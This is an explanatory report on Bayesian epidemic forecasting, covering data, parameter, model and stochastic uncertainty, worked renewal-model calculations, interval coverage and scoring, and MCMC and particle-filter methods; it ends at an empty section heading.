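# Bayesian epidemic forecasts that combine data, parameter, model and stochastic uncertainty, and how well their intervals have held up

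## The four sources of uncertainty and how a forecast is checked

An epidemic forecast predicts how many people will fall ill, enter hospital or die of an infectious disease over the coming days or weeks. The exact number is uncertain, so forecasters increasingly publish a predictive distribution, which assigns a probability to every possible count, and usually summarise it with prediction intervals. A 95% prediction interval is a range that should contain the eventual count 95 times in 100, and the 95% is called its nominal level.

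Bayesian statistics offers one way to build such a distribution. The forecaster starts with probabilities for the unknown quantities, updates them with data, and carries the remaining uncertainty into the forecast. Uncertainty about an epidemic has several sources, and a Bayesian calculation can in principle include them all. Only a comparison with later events can show whether the resulting intervals are wide enough.

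### Infections, case counts and two kinds of model

Almost nobody observes an infection as it happens. An infected person incubates the virus for some days, then may or may not develop symptoms, seek care, get tested and enter the official count. In *Accounting for uncertainty during a pandemic*, Zelner, Riou and colleagues (2021) describe these steps and stress that the reproduction number, R, comes at the end of this chain. R is the average number of people whom one infected person infects. An epidemic grows while R is above 1 and shrinks while it is below 1. Epidemiologists can only estimate R from surveillance data, so faults in the data carry over into the estimate.

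An epidemic's growth rate also depends on the generation interval, the time between a person's infection and the infections they cause. If R is 2, cases double roughly every three days with a three-day generation interval and roughly every ten days with a ten-day interval. Infection times are hard to observe, so modellers commonly substitute the time between the first symptoms of the infector and those of the person they infect. *An exact method for quantifying the reliability of end-of-epidemic declarations* also uses this approximation.

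Compartmental models sort the population into groups. In the SIR model, which goes back to Kermack and McKendrick in 1927, people are susceptible, infectious or recovered. The model assumes that everyone mixes evenly, so new infections occur at a rate proportional to the number of susceptible people times the number of infectious people. The epidemic slows as susceptible people run out. A modeller can run the model deterministically, as differential equations with one outcome for each choice of parameters, or stochastically, drawing each infection and recovery at random. The two versions agree on average when there are many infections, but their predictions can differ dramatically when there are few, as Swallow, Birrell and colleagues warn in *Challenges in estimation, uncertainty quantification and elicitation for pandemic modelling*, a Newton Institute preprint.

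A renewal model does without compartments and generates new infections directly from earlier ones:

Iₜ ~ Poisson(Rₜ × Λₜ), with Λₜ = w₁Iₜ₋₁ + w₂Iₜ₋₂ + w₃Iₜ₋₃ + …

Here Iₜ is the number of new cases on day t, and w₁, w₂, w₃ are the probabilities that the generation interval lasts one, two or three days. The sum Λₜ, the total infectiousness, weights each past case by how likely it is to cause a new infection today. The Poisson distribution is standard for counts of independent events, and its variance equals its mean.

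### A small Bayesian forecast

Parag and Donnelly (2020), in *Using information theory to optimise epidemic models for real-time prediction and estimation*, derive a forecast from the renewal model that is simple enough to work through by hand. As an invented example, suppose R has stayed constant for five days, during which officials counted 38 cases and the daily values of Λ add up to 31.

Before looking at the counts, the forecaster chooses a prior distribution for R. A gamma distribution (a flexible curve over the positive numbers) with shape 2 and rate 1 has mean 2 and puts 95% of its probability between 0.24 and 5.57, so it constrains R only weakly. The likelihood, given by the Poisson formula, is the probability of the observed counts under each possible value of R. Multiplying the prior by the likelihood and rescaling so that the probabilities add up to 1 gives the posterior distribution,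 which describes the probabilities of R given the data. With this prior, the posterior is also a gamma distribution, with shape 2 + 38 = 40 and rate 1 + 31 = 32. Its mean is 40/32 = 1.25, and its central 95% runs from 0.89 to 1.67. The epidemic is probably growing, but after only five days of counts it could still be shrinking.

Now suppose that tomorrow's Λ is 8. If R were exactly 1.25, tomorrow's count would follow a Poisson distribution with mean 10. Since R is uncertain, the forecaster averages over its posterior, and the predictive distribution becomes a negative binomial with the same mean μ and a larger variance:

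variance = μ + μ² / (a + i)

where a is the shape of the prior and i the number of cases in the window. That comes to 10 + 100/40 = 12.5. The 10 is chance in transmission, and the 2.5 is doubt about R. The 95% prediction interval runs from 4 to 18 cases, against 4 to 17 for a forecaster who knew R to be 1.25. One day ahead, with this much data, doubt about R hardly matters.

### Data, parameter, model and stochastic uncertainty

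The calculation includes parameter and stochastic uncertainty but leaves out data and model uncertainty. It treats the 38 cases as an exact count and assumes that the renewal model, with its constant R and known generation interval, is true.

Zelner and colleagues list three sources of uncertainty in a table: stochastic, parameter and model. They treat chance in who gets counted as stochastic uncertainty. Swallow and colleagues list observation error separately and divide model uncertainty into two parts, the choice between model structures and model discrepancy, which is the gap between reality and any mathematical approximation to it. This report keeps observation error separate but combines the two parts of model uncertainty, which gives four sources: data, parameter, model and stochastic.

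| Source | What is in doubt | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Data uncertainty | The counts, both those in hand and those the forecast is about | Late reports keep raising last week's admissions |
| Parameter uncertainty | The values of the model's quantities | R could be 0.9 or 1.6 |
| Model uncertainty | The model's structure and assumptions | People change their behaviour, but the model has constant contact rates |
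| Stochastic (aleatoric) uncertainty | Chance in transmission that would remain if the model and its parameters were known | One guest infects thirty people at a wedding |

Data uncertainty is worst for the most recent days, which matter most to a forecast. Analysts who keep only patients with a known outcome add to the problem by underestimating delays, because patients with slow outcomes are still missing. One remedy is to treat the true counts as unknown too. *A renewal-equation approach to estimating Rt and infectious disease case counts* does this with an algorithm that alternates between drawing R given the case counts and drawing the case counts given R. Revisions also affect the outcomes that evaluators use to judge a forecast. *Predictive performance of multi-model ensemble forecasts of COVID-19 across European nations* excluded forecasts for any week whose data point was later revised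 by more than 5%, and for the week after. This makes the comparison of models cleaner but leaves out weeks in which officials still had to act.

Parameter uncertainty can persist no matter how many cases are recorded. Zelner and colleagues note that several combinations of R, generation interval, incubation period and starting date can produce the same case curve. Modellers therefore need information from outside the case data about some of these parameters, and a modeller who is too certain of the generation interval will also be too certain of R.

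An early COVID-19 model from the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation in Seattle is an example of model failure. It fitted a symmetric bell-shaped curve to deaths, so a steep rise implied an equally steep fall, and it predicted a much faster decline than other models did. Allowing for more uncertainty in the curve's height or width would not have fixed this, because the curve would still have been symmetric.

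Stochastic uncertainty is largest when there are few cases. Two introductions of the same pathogen with the same R can cause very different epidemics, depending on whether an early case happens to infect many people. The number of people each case infects is overdispersed, meaning its variance is larger than its mean, so modellers draw it from a negative binomial distribution.

How uncertainty is divided among the four sources depends on the model. In the worked example, suppose the forecaster trusts R to have been constant for only one day, with 8 cases and a Λ of 7. The posterior mean is still 1.25 and the predicted mean still 10, but the variance rises to 10 + 100/10 = 20 and the interval widens to 3 to 20. This increase in parameter uncertainty comes only from changing the assumption about how long R stays constant. For this reason, Parag and Donnelly treat the window length as a hypothesis,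 and they find that windows that are too long produce estimates that are both systematically wrong and overconfident.

The choice of model affects which source of uncertainty a variation is assigned to. If a model holds R constant, any shift in behaviour is a failure of the model. NFIDD's *Forecasting concepts*, from a course on nowcasting and forecasting infectious diseases, lets R drift from day to day as a random walk, so the same shift becomes one of the random paths the model allows. A deterministic SIR model has no randomness in transmission, so when a modeller fits one to data, the reporting-noise term absorbs the random ups and downs of the real epidemic. Zelner and colleagues leave open what to do when nobody can separate noise in transmission from noise and bias in reporting.

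Parameter uncertainty is always conditional on a model, and a bad model can have a misleadingly tight posterior, as Swallow and colleagues point out. This mattered for estimates of Germany's R during COVID-19, where 95% intervals from different groups varied widely in how often they contained later estimates. *Why are different estimates of the effective reproductive number so different?* compares the intervals that several groups published in real time with later consolidated estimates. One method's intervals always contained the later value. Those from another, which ran a popular software package on its default settings, contained it about 25% of the time, and about 10% for the most recent days. A third group's intervals did considerably better after the group revised them to account for more sources of uncertainty. The later values are also estimates, so the comparison tests consistency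 more than accuracy.

### Coverage, calibration and sharpness

Forecasts of reported counts allow a firmer test because the actual count eventually becomes known. NFIDD's *End of course summary* defines forecasting as making unconditional statements about the future. A projection instead describes what would happen under stated conditions, such as schools closing in two weeks. If the schools stay open, the projection can differ widely from the actual count without having been wrong. A forecast's horizon is how far ahead it predicts. Evaluators usually report results separately for each horizon because accuracy tends to fall as the horizon lengthens.

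Coverage is the share of outcomes that fall inside prediction intervals of a given nominal level. If 95% intervals contain 80 of 100 outcomes, their coverage is 80% and the forecasts are overconfident. Calibration is broader and means that stated probabilities match observed frequencies at every level. Sharpness is how narrow the intervals are, and it depends only on the forecast. A forecaster could get high coverage by always predicting between zero and a million cases, so the usual goal is to be as sharp as possible while staying calibrated. *Evaluating Forecasts with scoringutils in R* (Bosse, Gruson and colleagues, 2022) takes this goal from earlier statistical work.

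The position of each outcome within its predictive distribution gives a finer check than coverage. In the worked example, a count of 12 would be at about the 77th percentile and a count of 19 at about the 99th. Statisticians call this position the probability integral transform, or PIT. If the forecasts are calibrated, outcomes fall in each tenth of the distribution equally often, so a histogram of the PIT values is flat. Counts need a small correction because they are whole numbers. A U-shaped histogram means that too many outcomes fell in the tails because the intervals were too narrow, while a hump in the middle means that the intervals were too wide. A peak at the low end means that outcomes were often lower than expected, so the forecasts were too high.

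*Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format* (Bracher, Ray and colleagues, 2021) gives an example of the hump. Two statistical models forecast US influenza one week ahead in the 2016–17 season, and their 80% intervals contained 88% and 100% of the outcomes. For the model with 100% coverage, hardly any outcomes fell in the lowest or highest tenth.

### Scoring an interval

To compare forecasters, it helps to have one number that rewards narrow intervals and punishes misses. For an interval from l to u with nominal level 1 − α, and an outcome y, the interval score is

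IS = (u − l) + (2/α) × max(l − y, 0) + (2/α) × max(y − u, 0)

A lower score is better. The first term is the interval's width, and the other two penalize outcomes below or above the interval. In the worked example, the 80% interval runs from 6 to 15 cases, so α = 0.2 and each case by which the outcome misses the interval adds 2/0.2 = 10 points. If 12 cases occur, the score is just the width, 9. If 19 occur, it is 9 + 10 × (19 − 15) = 49.

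The weighted interval score combines K such intervals with the predictive median m:

WIS = [ ½ × |y − m| + Σₖ (αₖ/2) × ISₖ ] / (K + ½)

With the median of 10, the 80% interval and the 95% interval of 4 to 18, an outcome of 19 gives a score of (4.5 + 4.9 + 1.35)/2.5 = 4.3. The score is in the same units as the data, in this case cases of disease, and for a single-number forecast it equals the absolute error. The US COVID-19 Forecast Hub, which collected forecasts from many teams, used eleven intervals. Both scores are proper, so forecasters get their best expected score by reporting what they believe.

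A good weighted interval score does not guarantee good coverage, so both are needed to judge whether intervals held up. Bracher and colleagues compare two forecasts for an outcome of 190, one with mean 60 and standard deviation 31, the other with mean 80 and standard deviation about 27. The second has the better weighted interval score (87.8 against 103.9, where lower is better) because it came closer to the outcome. The first has the better logarithmic score, which depends only on the probability given to the actual outcome, because its tails were heavier. In the same influenza season, two models did well on interval scores but exceptionally badly on the logarithmic score because their central predictions were accurate but their distributions were too narrow.

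### Good averages, bad weeks

Coverage is an average, so it doesn't show when the misses happened. Suppose 95% intervals are issued weekly for many places over forty weeks. If they contain every outcome in thirty-six quiet weeks but only half the outcomes in the four weeks around the peak, overall coverage is exactly 95%, even though the forecasts failed when hospitals needed them. The PIT histogram may not reveal this failure either, because overly wide intervals in quiet weeks put too many values in the middle, turning points put too many at the ends, and the combined histogram can look flat. Bosse and colleagues caution that a flat histogram does not show that forecasts are calibrated in every relevant sense.

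Real forecasts show the same pattern. FluSight is an influenza forecasting challenge that the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention runs, and its ensemble takes the median of the participating models' forecasts at each probability level. Mathis, Webber and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of FluSight influenza forecasting in the 2021–22 and 2022–23 seasons*, report these figures for its 95% intervals:

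| Season and horizon | Coverage over the season | Lowest coverage in any week |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2021–22, one week ahead | 89% | 75% |
| 2021–22, four weeks ahead | 83% | 62% |
| 2022–23, one week ahead | 86% | 29% |
| 2022–23, four weeks ahead | 78% | 15% |

The 29% coverage occurred in late November 2022, as weekly admissions rose steeply towards a peak of 26,600 in early December. Coverage also dropped sharply during COVID-19 waves. Around the arrival of Omicron, according to *Challenges of COVID-19 Case Forecasting in the US, 2020–2021*, case counts fell outside the ensemble's 95% intervals in most places at every horizon.

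Turning points are hard to forecast because most models extend the recent trend. On a simulated outbreak, NFIDD's random-walk model does well for about a week and then overshoots, because R falls steadily while the model keeps it level on average and only widens the spread around it. In NFIDD's *Forecast evaluation*, which scores repeated forecasts of the same outbreak, much of the overprediction comes from around the peak. Wide intervals can contain the observed values despite such errors. Australia's COVID-19 ensemble also tended to overshoot peaks, but in the examples from March to May 2022 in *Ensemble forecasts of COVID-19 activity to support Australia's pandemic response*, the observed peaks fell inside its intervals.

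### Thousands of forecasts, few tests

The 2022–23 FluSight season had about 30 weekly rounds, 52 places and four horizons, so a model that submitted every forecast made more than 6,000. These forecasts are far from independent, so they estimate the coverage of a 95% interval less precisely than the same number of independent tests, which would give it to within a fraction of a percentage point. Influenza rises in many states at once, and a method that misses the rise in one state will probably miss it in neighbouring ones. Successive rounds also overlap, since one week's admissions are the target of four forecasts made in different weeks.

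If 52 places each had an independent 86% chance of landing inside the interval, coverage in a single week would vary around 86% with a standard deviation of about 5 percentage points. The week at 29% is almost twelve standard deviations below 86%, so something common to most of the country went wrong that week. If the misses in n places have an average correlation ρ, a week's coverage is about as informative as coverage from n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent places. For 52 places and a correlation of 0.2, that is fewer than five.

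*Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification for Weather Forecasting* (Mariya, 2026) measured the same problem in weather forecasts, testing 90% intervals for temperature on a global grid over three years. Intervals fitted separately to each grid cell had average coverage close to 90%. But the share of cells covered each day varied with 3 to 10 times the variance expected if cells were independent, so a grid worth about 1,660 independent cells behaved like one of roughly 170 to 550. Most of the excess came from days when errors were large across much of the globe, and misses also clustered in time. The variance ratio will differ for epidemics, and national waves and shared holidays could well make it higher.

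Standard significance tests do not solve this problem. Bosse and colleagues advise against formal tests of calibration in most applied settings because the positions of outcomes are often correlated. Bracher and colleagues note that the most common test for comparing two forecasters has no widely accepted extension to many locations. The number of waves is a more cautious measure of the evidence. The evaluated weeks of the two FluSight seasons include thousands of forecasts from each regular participant but only two waves of influenza.

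## How the four uncertainties enter one predictive distribution

The worked example in the previous section had an exact formula because it left out data and model uncertainty. With those included, there is usually no exact formula, so forecasters average over the unknowns by simulation.

### The predictive integral

Write D for the data available today, y for a future count, such as next week's reported cases, and z for the infections that will produce it. The predictive distribution is

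p(y | D) = Σₘ P(m | D) ∫∫∫ p(θ, x | D, m) × p(z | x, θ, m) × p(y | z, θ, m) dz dx dθ

where the vertical bar means "given". Each factor carries part of the uncertainty:

- P(m | D) is the weight of model m, meaning the probability that it is the right model given the data. Adding over m brings in model uncertainty.
- p(θ, x | D, m) is the joint posterior distribution of the parameters θ and the current state x. The state is what has already happened but nobody has fully observed, mainly the number of infections on each recent day. This factor carries parameter uncertainty and half of data uncertainty, the doubt about where the epidemic stands today.
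- p(z | x, θ, m) gives the probability of each possible course of future transmission for a known starting point and known parameters. It carries stochastic uncertainty.
- p(y | z, θ, m) describes how infections turn into reports. It carries the other half of data uncertainty, the noise in the future count.

The integral signs mean averaging over every possible value of z, x and θ. For whole numbers such as infections, the integrals are sums.

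The sum over m includes only models that someone has specified. If they all assume that people will not change their behaviour, averaging them does not protect the forecast against such a change. A discrepancy term can widen each model's predictive distribution to allow for this kind of error. Choosing the weights is also hard. Many Bayesian forecasts use only one model, which amounts to giving it a weight of 1.

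### Sampling from the integral

Nobody can solve this integral on paper for a realistic epidemic model, but a computer can draw samples from it:

1. Draw a model, with probability equal to its weight.
2. Draw that model's parameters and current state together from their posterior.
3. Simulate transmission forward from that state, letting chance decide each infection.
4. Simulate the reporting of those infections, including missed cases and delays.
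5. Record the resulting count and go back to step 1.

After 10,000 rounds, the recorded counts are a sample from the predictive distribution. The forecaster sorts them, and the 250th and 9,750th values bound the 95% interval. One simulated epidemic per draw is enough, because repeating the whole loop averages over both parameters and chance. If R can drift, the simulation in step 3 also includes random future changes in R. *A primer on inference and prediction with epidemic renewal models* (Steyn, Parag and colleagues, 2025) describes this as a missing-data problem, in which the forecaster keeps simulating infections past the last observation and then draws the reports not yet observed.

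Forecasters have to draw parameter values jointly, because only some combinations fit the data. Alahmadi, Belet and colleagues (2020), in *Influencing public health policy with data-informed mathematical models of infectious diseases*, show this for the SIR model. Early in an epidemic, infections grow at the rate β − γ, where β is the transmission rate and γ the recovery rate. Both β = 0.3 with γ = 0.2 and β = 0.15 with γ = 0.05 give growth of 0.1 a day. If a forecaster drew β and γ separately, some simulations would combine β = 0.3 with γ = 0.05 and grow at 0.25 a day, which the data rule out.

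The two compatible pairs give the same forecast only while conditions stay the same. If an intervention halves β, the epidemic shrinks by about 5% a day with γ = 0.2 but keeps growing by about 2.5% a day with γ = 0.05. A forecaster who draws from the joint posterior will include both outcomes.

### One generation, worked by hand

Suppose 100 people are infected now and we want to forecast reported cases in the next generation, the people those 100 infect. Model A has a reproduction number (R) of 1.2 and model B has one of 0.9, each with a standard deviation of 0.1. The two models have equal weight. The number of people each case infects follows a negative binomial distribution with dispersion k = 0.5, so its variance is R + R²/k = R + 2R². A low k means a few people cause most infections. Each new infection has a 50% chance of being reported.

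Model A predicts 60 reports on average and model B predicts 45, so the combined mean is 52.5. The law of total variance splits the spread around that mean. For a count Y and any unknown U,

Var(Y) = E[Var(Y | U)] + Var(E[Y | U])

The first term is the average variance that would remain if U were known, and the second is the variance in the expected count as U changes. Applying the law repeatedly gives four parts:

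| Source | Calculation | Variance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reporting | 105 × ½ × ½ | 26.25 |
| Chance in transmission | ¼ × 100 × 3.32 | 83 |
| Parameters | (½ × 100 × 0.1)² | 25 |
| Model | (½ × 100 × 0.15)² | 56.25 |
| Total | | 190.5 |

In the reporting row, 105 is the expected number of new infections, and each has a ½ chance of being reported, which gives a variance of ½ × ½ per infection. In the transmission row, 3.32 is the average of R + 2R² over both models and over the uncertainty about R within each. Reporting half the infections halves every deviation, which divides the variance by four. The last two rows come from the expected number of reports, 50 × R. An error of 0.1 in R changes this number by 5, and each model's R differs from the average of 1.05 by 0.15, which changes it by 7.5.

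The standard deviation of the forecast is therefore 13.8 reports, compared with 5 from parameter uncertainty alone. If the distributions are roughly normal, a 95% interval based only on parameter uncertainty runs from 43 to 62, while the full interval runs from 25 to 80. If the full calculation is right, the narrow interval will contain the outcome only about half the time.

These proportions depend on the size of the epidemic. The variances from reporting and chance in transmission grow in proportion to the number of infections, but those from parameters and models grow with its square. With 10,000 current infections instead of 100, reporting and chance in transmission would make up a little over 1% of the variance, down from 57%. The example covers only one generation, so it leaves out the way chance accumulates over successive generations.

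### An uncertain starting point

So far the example has treated the 100 current infections as a known number. A real forecaster might know only that 50 cases were reported and that each infection had a one-half chance of being reported. If every total was equally likely beforehand, the posterior for the number of infections has a mean of 101 and a standard deviation of 10.

If the mean number of current infections is rounded to 100, a standard deviation of 10 around it adds 28.4 to the predictive variance. An error of 10 infections today becomes an error of about 5.25 reports in the next generation (10 × 1.05 × ½), which contributes 27.6. The remaining 0.8 comes from the interaction between uncertainty in current infections and uncertainty in R. The total variance rises to 218.9 and the standard deviation to 14.8.

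This assumes that errors in the current count and in R are unrelated. They often go together, because if today's true count is higher than it looks, the epidemic has probably also been growing faster than it looks. If the two errors had a correlation of 0.5, the variance would be about 246 and the standard deviation 15.7. A forecaster who drew the state and the parameters separately would miss this correlation.

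*Prediction in ecology* (Dietze, 2017) derives a similar division of forecast variance for ecological systems in general, where each source contributes its own variance times the square of the forecast's sensitivity to it. Uncertainty about the starting point grows exponentially in unstable systems and fades in stable ones. For an epidemic with few immune people, the boundary between the two is R = 1. An error of 10 infections becomes about 25 after five generations if R is 1.2, and about 6 if R is 0.9. The error stays the same percentage of the epidemic, because both grow or shrink by the same factor.

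### Missed cases, delays and revisions

When the reporting probability is unknown, a forecaster can estimate it together with transmission. In *Towards Improved Uncertainty Quantification of Stochastic Epidemic Models Using Sequential Monte Carlo*, Fadikar, Stevens and colleagues (2024) tried this on a simulated COVID-19 epidemic based on Chicago. They drew 25,000 combinations of transmission rate and reporting probability, ran each with 20 random seeds, and favoured the runs that resembled the observed counts. They learned more from the data about transmission than about reporting, partly because they had started with a strong prior for reporting. Adding death counts, which they assumed were complete, reduced the uncertainty.

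An unknown reporting probability does little harm to a forecast of reports if it stays constant. Fifty reports could mean 100 infections at a probability of one half or 200 at one quarter, but both lead to an expected 50 × R reports in the next generation. The probability matters when the forecast is for infections, when immunity starts to slow the epidemic, or when reporting changes. In the simulation by Fadikar and colleagues, the reporting probability rises from 0.7 to 0.85. That alone increases reports by 21%, and a model that assumes constant reporting could fit the increase only as higher transmission.

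Delays make the most recent counts too low. Suppose that a share F(d) of a day's eventual reports arrives within d days. The expected count so far for a day that was d days ago is then

expected reports so far = infections × reporting probability × F(d)

If 30 reports have arrived and F(d) is 0.6, the eventual count should be about 50. Estimating the present from incomplete reports is called nowcasting. Because chance affects which reports have already arrived, the eventual count has a standard deviation of about 6. Uncertainty about F(d) can matter more, since the expected total is 60 if the true share is 0.5 and 43 if it is 0.7. A full forecast includes both uncertainties by drawing a delay distribution and then a completed count for each recent day. This formula only allows counts to rise, so data from an agency that also deletes duplicates or moves cases between dates need a different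 reporting model. The forecaster also has to decide whether y is the count as first published or after revision.

Infections are also reported after a delay. In a model for New Zealand's COVID-19 cases from April to July 2024, Steyn and colleagues spread each day's infections over later report dates, using a delay with a mean of 5.5 days. Fewer cases were reported at weekends, and the researchers compared a model that included this weekly pattern with one that ignored it. The model without it fitted the pattern as noise, so its estimate of excess variation in reporting was almost seven times as high. On four-week projections, its error was about 1.5 times as large by the continuous ranked probability score, which, like the weighted interval score, assesses the whole predictive distribution. Both models' 95% intervals contained every later count, so they were probably too wide, though four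 weeks of one epidemic is a small test.

### What the shortcuts leave out

Forecasters often simplify one or more of the steps. In the worked example, with 100 known infections, the effects are:

| Calculation | Mean | Variance | Standard deviation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Full calculation | 52.5 | 190.5 | 13.8 |
| Best-fit R in each model | 52.5 | 165 | 12.8 |
| Deterministic transmission | 52.5 | 107.5 | 10.4 |
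| Model A only | 60 | 157.5 | 12.5 |
| Model A only, with best-fit R and deterministic transmission | 60 | 30 | 5.5 |

Fixing parameters at their best-fit values can be decisive near a threshold, even when the loss looks small. *The Importance of being Uncertain*, a poster on epidemic prediction by Jewell and Roberts, gives the example of a reproduction number, R, estimated at 0.999. Taken as exact, this estimate implies that the epidemic will die out. If its standard deviation is 0.1, there is almost a 50% chance that R is above 1 and that a large outbreak is possible.

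A forecaster who fixes the generation interval, the reporting delay or the infectious period treats an estimate from other data as exact. Allowing for uncertainty in these quantities can widen the forecaster's intervals so that they contain the true value more often, even if the central estimates get worse. In simulations for *Estimating the Instantaneous Reproduction Number With Imperfect Data* (2023), a standard method's way of allowing for uncertainty about the serial interval (the time between symptoms in one case and in the next) improved the coverage of its intervals for R but made the estimates of R much less accurate and more biased.

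**Deterministic transmission** removes the largest part of the variance in the example. It can also make the parameters look too certain, because the model can't attribute an unusually high or low run of infections to chance. King, Domenech de Cellès and colleagues (2015), in *Avoidable errors in the modelling of outbreaks of emerging pathogens*, warn that some widely used modelling practices cause large forecast errors and make forecasters far too confident. Fitting to cumulative counts can also cause overconfidence, because each total includes the cases in the one before. *Mathematical modeling of the West Africa Ebola epidemic*, a review, found that intervals for the basic reproduction number (R when everyone is susceptible) were typically about 85% narrower in models fitted to cumulative counts than in models fitted to weekly or similar counts. The comparison covers only 16 estimates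 from different studies, so other differences between the models may have contributed.

A forecast from model A alone has a 95% interval of 35 to 85 reports, using a normal approximation. If model B is right, almost one outcome in five will fall below that interval. Real models can disagree much more. Steyn and colleagues fitted two models to New Zealand's first COVID-19 wave, and the 95% intervals for the peak of R did not overlap. The simple model estimated a peak of 6.8 (4.9 to 10.3). The other, which separated imported from local cases and allowed for reporting noise, estimated 1.7 (1.2 to 2.4).

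A forecast from one model can also be badly wrong despite a careful Bayesian analysis. *Bayesian data assimilation provides rapid decision support for vector-borne diseases* (2015) describes forecasts that overestimated how many herds a livestock disease would infect in New Zealand. Even in the best of three analyses, the number detected by August was at the "0.01 percentile" of the predictive distribution, below the lower end of a 95% interval. The forecast maps still gave a good idea of where the disease would spread.

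### Markov chain Monte Carlo with unobserved infections

Every version of the procedure needs draws from the joint posterior of parameters and current state. Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC) is the oldest general way to get them. The likelihood depends on infection times, which surveillance rarely records, so the algorithm treats them as additional unknowns. *Data-Driven Risk Assessment from Small Scale Epidemics*, which applies the method to swine fever, gives the posterior as

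p(θ, infection times | detection times) ∝ p(detection times, infection times | θ) × p(θ)

where ∝ means "proportional to". The first factor on the right is the probability that a simulation with parameters θ would produce exactly this epidemic, and it is easy to calculate once every infection time has a value. The algorithm starts with a guess for all the unknowns and then repeats these steps:

1. Propose slightly different parameters. Accept them if they make the right-hand side larger. If they make it smaller, say by a factor of three, accept them with probability one third, and otherwise keep the old ones.
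2. Propose a new infection time for one of the infected farms, and accept or reject it by a similar rule.
3. Propose adding an infection that nobody has detected yet, or deleting one added earlier.
4. Save the current parameters and infections.

After an initial period, which the analyst discards, the chain visits each combination of parameters and infections in proportion to its posterior probability. The forecast can therefore use the saved values as posterior draws. Steps that add or delete infections change the number of unknowns, so they require a modified acceptance rule known as reversible jump MCMC.

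*Enhancing Bayesian risk prediction for epidemics using contact tracing* (Jewell and Roberts, 2012) shows how this deals with detection delays. For each detected farm, the likelihood includes the probability of its particular delay. For each infected farm not yet detected, it includes the probability of remaining undetected so far. With the delay distribution in the paper's example, this probability is 86% for a farm infected three days ago and 2% for one infected a week ago, so the algorithm readily adds recent undetected infections and rarely adds old ones.

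The method requires a lot of computation because any infected farm might have infected any susceptible one. *Networks and the Epidemiology of Infectious Disease* notes that the computation grows with the number of infectives times the number of susceptibles. For the 2001 foot-and-mouth epidemic in Cumbria, where 1,021 of 5,378 farms were infected, that is about 4.4 million pairs, and for all of Great Britain it would be about 270 million. The analyst also has to rerun the chain on the whole dataset whenever new data arrive.

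MCMC can also fail without an obvious sign. If the chain moves slowly, thousands of saved values may contain very little independent information, and the posterior can look narrower than it is. This happens easily with unobserved infections, because the infectious period and the infection times constrain each other, so neither can change much while the other is held fixed. One remedy is to change the infectious period and shift many infection times in the same step. Running several chains from different starting points can reveal the problem.

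Some newer methods avoid computing the likelihood. In neural posterior estimation, a neural network learns from simulated epidemics which parameters tend to produce which data, then gives an approximate posterior for the real data. *Neural Posterior Estimation for Spatial Individual-Level Epidemic Models* (2026) compares this method with MCMC on three weeks of the 2001 foot-and-mouth epidemic. Both methods fit the same model, so the comparison can expose errors in the approximation but not in the model.

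### An early fully Bayesian forecast for farms

Jewell, Kypraios and colleagues (2009), in *Bayesian Analysis for Emerging Infectious Diseases*, combined these pieces in what they called a "fully Bayesian methodology" for forecasting an epidemic in progress. They modelled farms instead of individual animals. A farm could be susceptible, infected, notified (the authorities had detected the disease) or removed after culling. The infection rate between two farms depended on distance and on business links, such as deliveries from the same feed mill.

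Their forecasting example was avian influenza among 8,636 British poultry farms. Britain had not had a major outbreak, so they simulated one that infected 375 farms over 77 days and analysed it as if it were happening. Two weeks after the first detection, the authorities would have known of 10 infected farms but not of another 15. The algorithm estimated the number of undetected infected farms and gave every apparently healthy farm a probability of already being infected. It overestimated the number early on, when the priors still had a strong influence, and improved later.

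To forecast, they drew parameters at random from the posterior and simulated the rest of the epidemic, which gave each farm a probability of infection. They could also use these simulations to estimate how large an epidemic would be if it started at a particular farm. The expected size was 3 farms for one source and 184 for another. On a server with eight dual-core processors, 100,000 MCMC iterations took 4.5 hours, fast enough for daily use.

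The forecast included parameter uncertainty, chance in transmission and uncertainty about who was already infected. It left out model uncertainty, though Jewell and colleagues planned to add model choice in later work. They fixed the distribution of the time from infection to detection using published studies and expert opinion. They had no data on feed-mill and slaughterhouse contacts for about 70% of farms, so they simulated the contact rates and treated them as known. "Fully Bayesian" therefore described how they handled the unknowns within one model. The outbreak was simulated, so the example could not show whether the forecasts would have good coverage in a real one.

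Jewell and Roberts later tested whether such forecasts could guide inspections. They simulated 500 outbreaks for each of several strategies, with inspectors able to visit 15 farms a day. Without active inspections, an outbreak led to the culling of 204 farms on average. The average fell to 120 when inspectors visited random farms near known cases, to 48 when they visited the farms most likely to be infected, and to 19 when the forecasts also used contact-tracing data. The forecasts were therefore useful for choosing farms, but the size of any one outbreak remained very uncertain: even with contact tracing, the 95% range was 2 to 204 farms. The simulations assumed a perfect test and immediate culling, which probably made the benefit look larger than it would be in practice.

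Similar methods are still in use. *A modelling assessment of the impact of control measures* (2026) uses MCMC to fit sixteen parameters of a model of avian influenza in British poultry. It fixes a seventeenth, the shape of the relationship between distance and transmission, at a value from earlier studies.

### Particle filters

A particle filter updates a forecast without going back to the beginning. It keeps a large number of simulated epidemics, called particles, and repeats three steps whenever a new count arrives:

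1. Simulate each particle forward to the date of the new count.
2. Give each particle a weight equal to the probability of the observed count if that particle were the true epidemic.
3. Draw a new set of particles from the old ones, with replacement, in proportion to the weights.

Suppose 10 cases are reported today, half of infections get reported, and three particles have 8, 20 and 40 new infections. The particle with 8 has zero weight, since 8 infections cannot produce 10 reports. The weights for 20 and 40 are 0.176 and 0.0008, so almost every particle in the new set will be a copy of the one with 20 infections. The copies then diverge again, because chance affects each one separately in the next step.

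The method needs only a simulator for transmission and a formula for the reporting probabilities, so it works for models whose full likelihood nobody can write down. It also handles whole numbers of infections directly, which some popular MCMC software cannot do. Continuing to simulate the particles after the last observation produces a forecast.

After many steps of copying, most particles descend from a few ancestors, a problem called degeneracy. They then share the same early history and understate the uncertainty about it. Steyn and colleagues reduce this problem by resampling only the recent part of each history. That part must be longer than the longest serial interval and reporting delay in the model. They find that 100,000 particles give stable estimates for their examples.

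The filter fails more seriously when no particle is close to reality. Because the weights are relative, it then copies the least bad particles and may produce a narrow interval in the wrong place. Fadikar and colleagues warn about this, and also that even a very large number of particles covers the possibilities thinly when a model has many parameters. They suggest using more particles, letting parameters vary over time, and allowing for mismatch between the model and the data. The last two change the model as well as the algorithm, and usually widen the forecast.

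### Learning the parameters too

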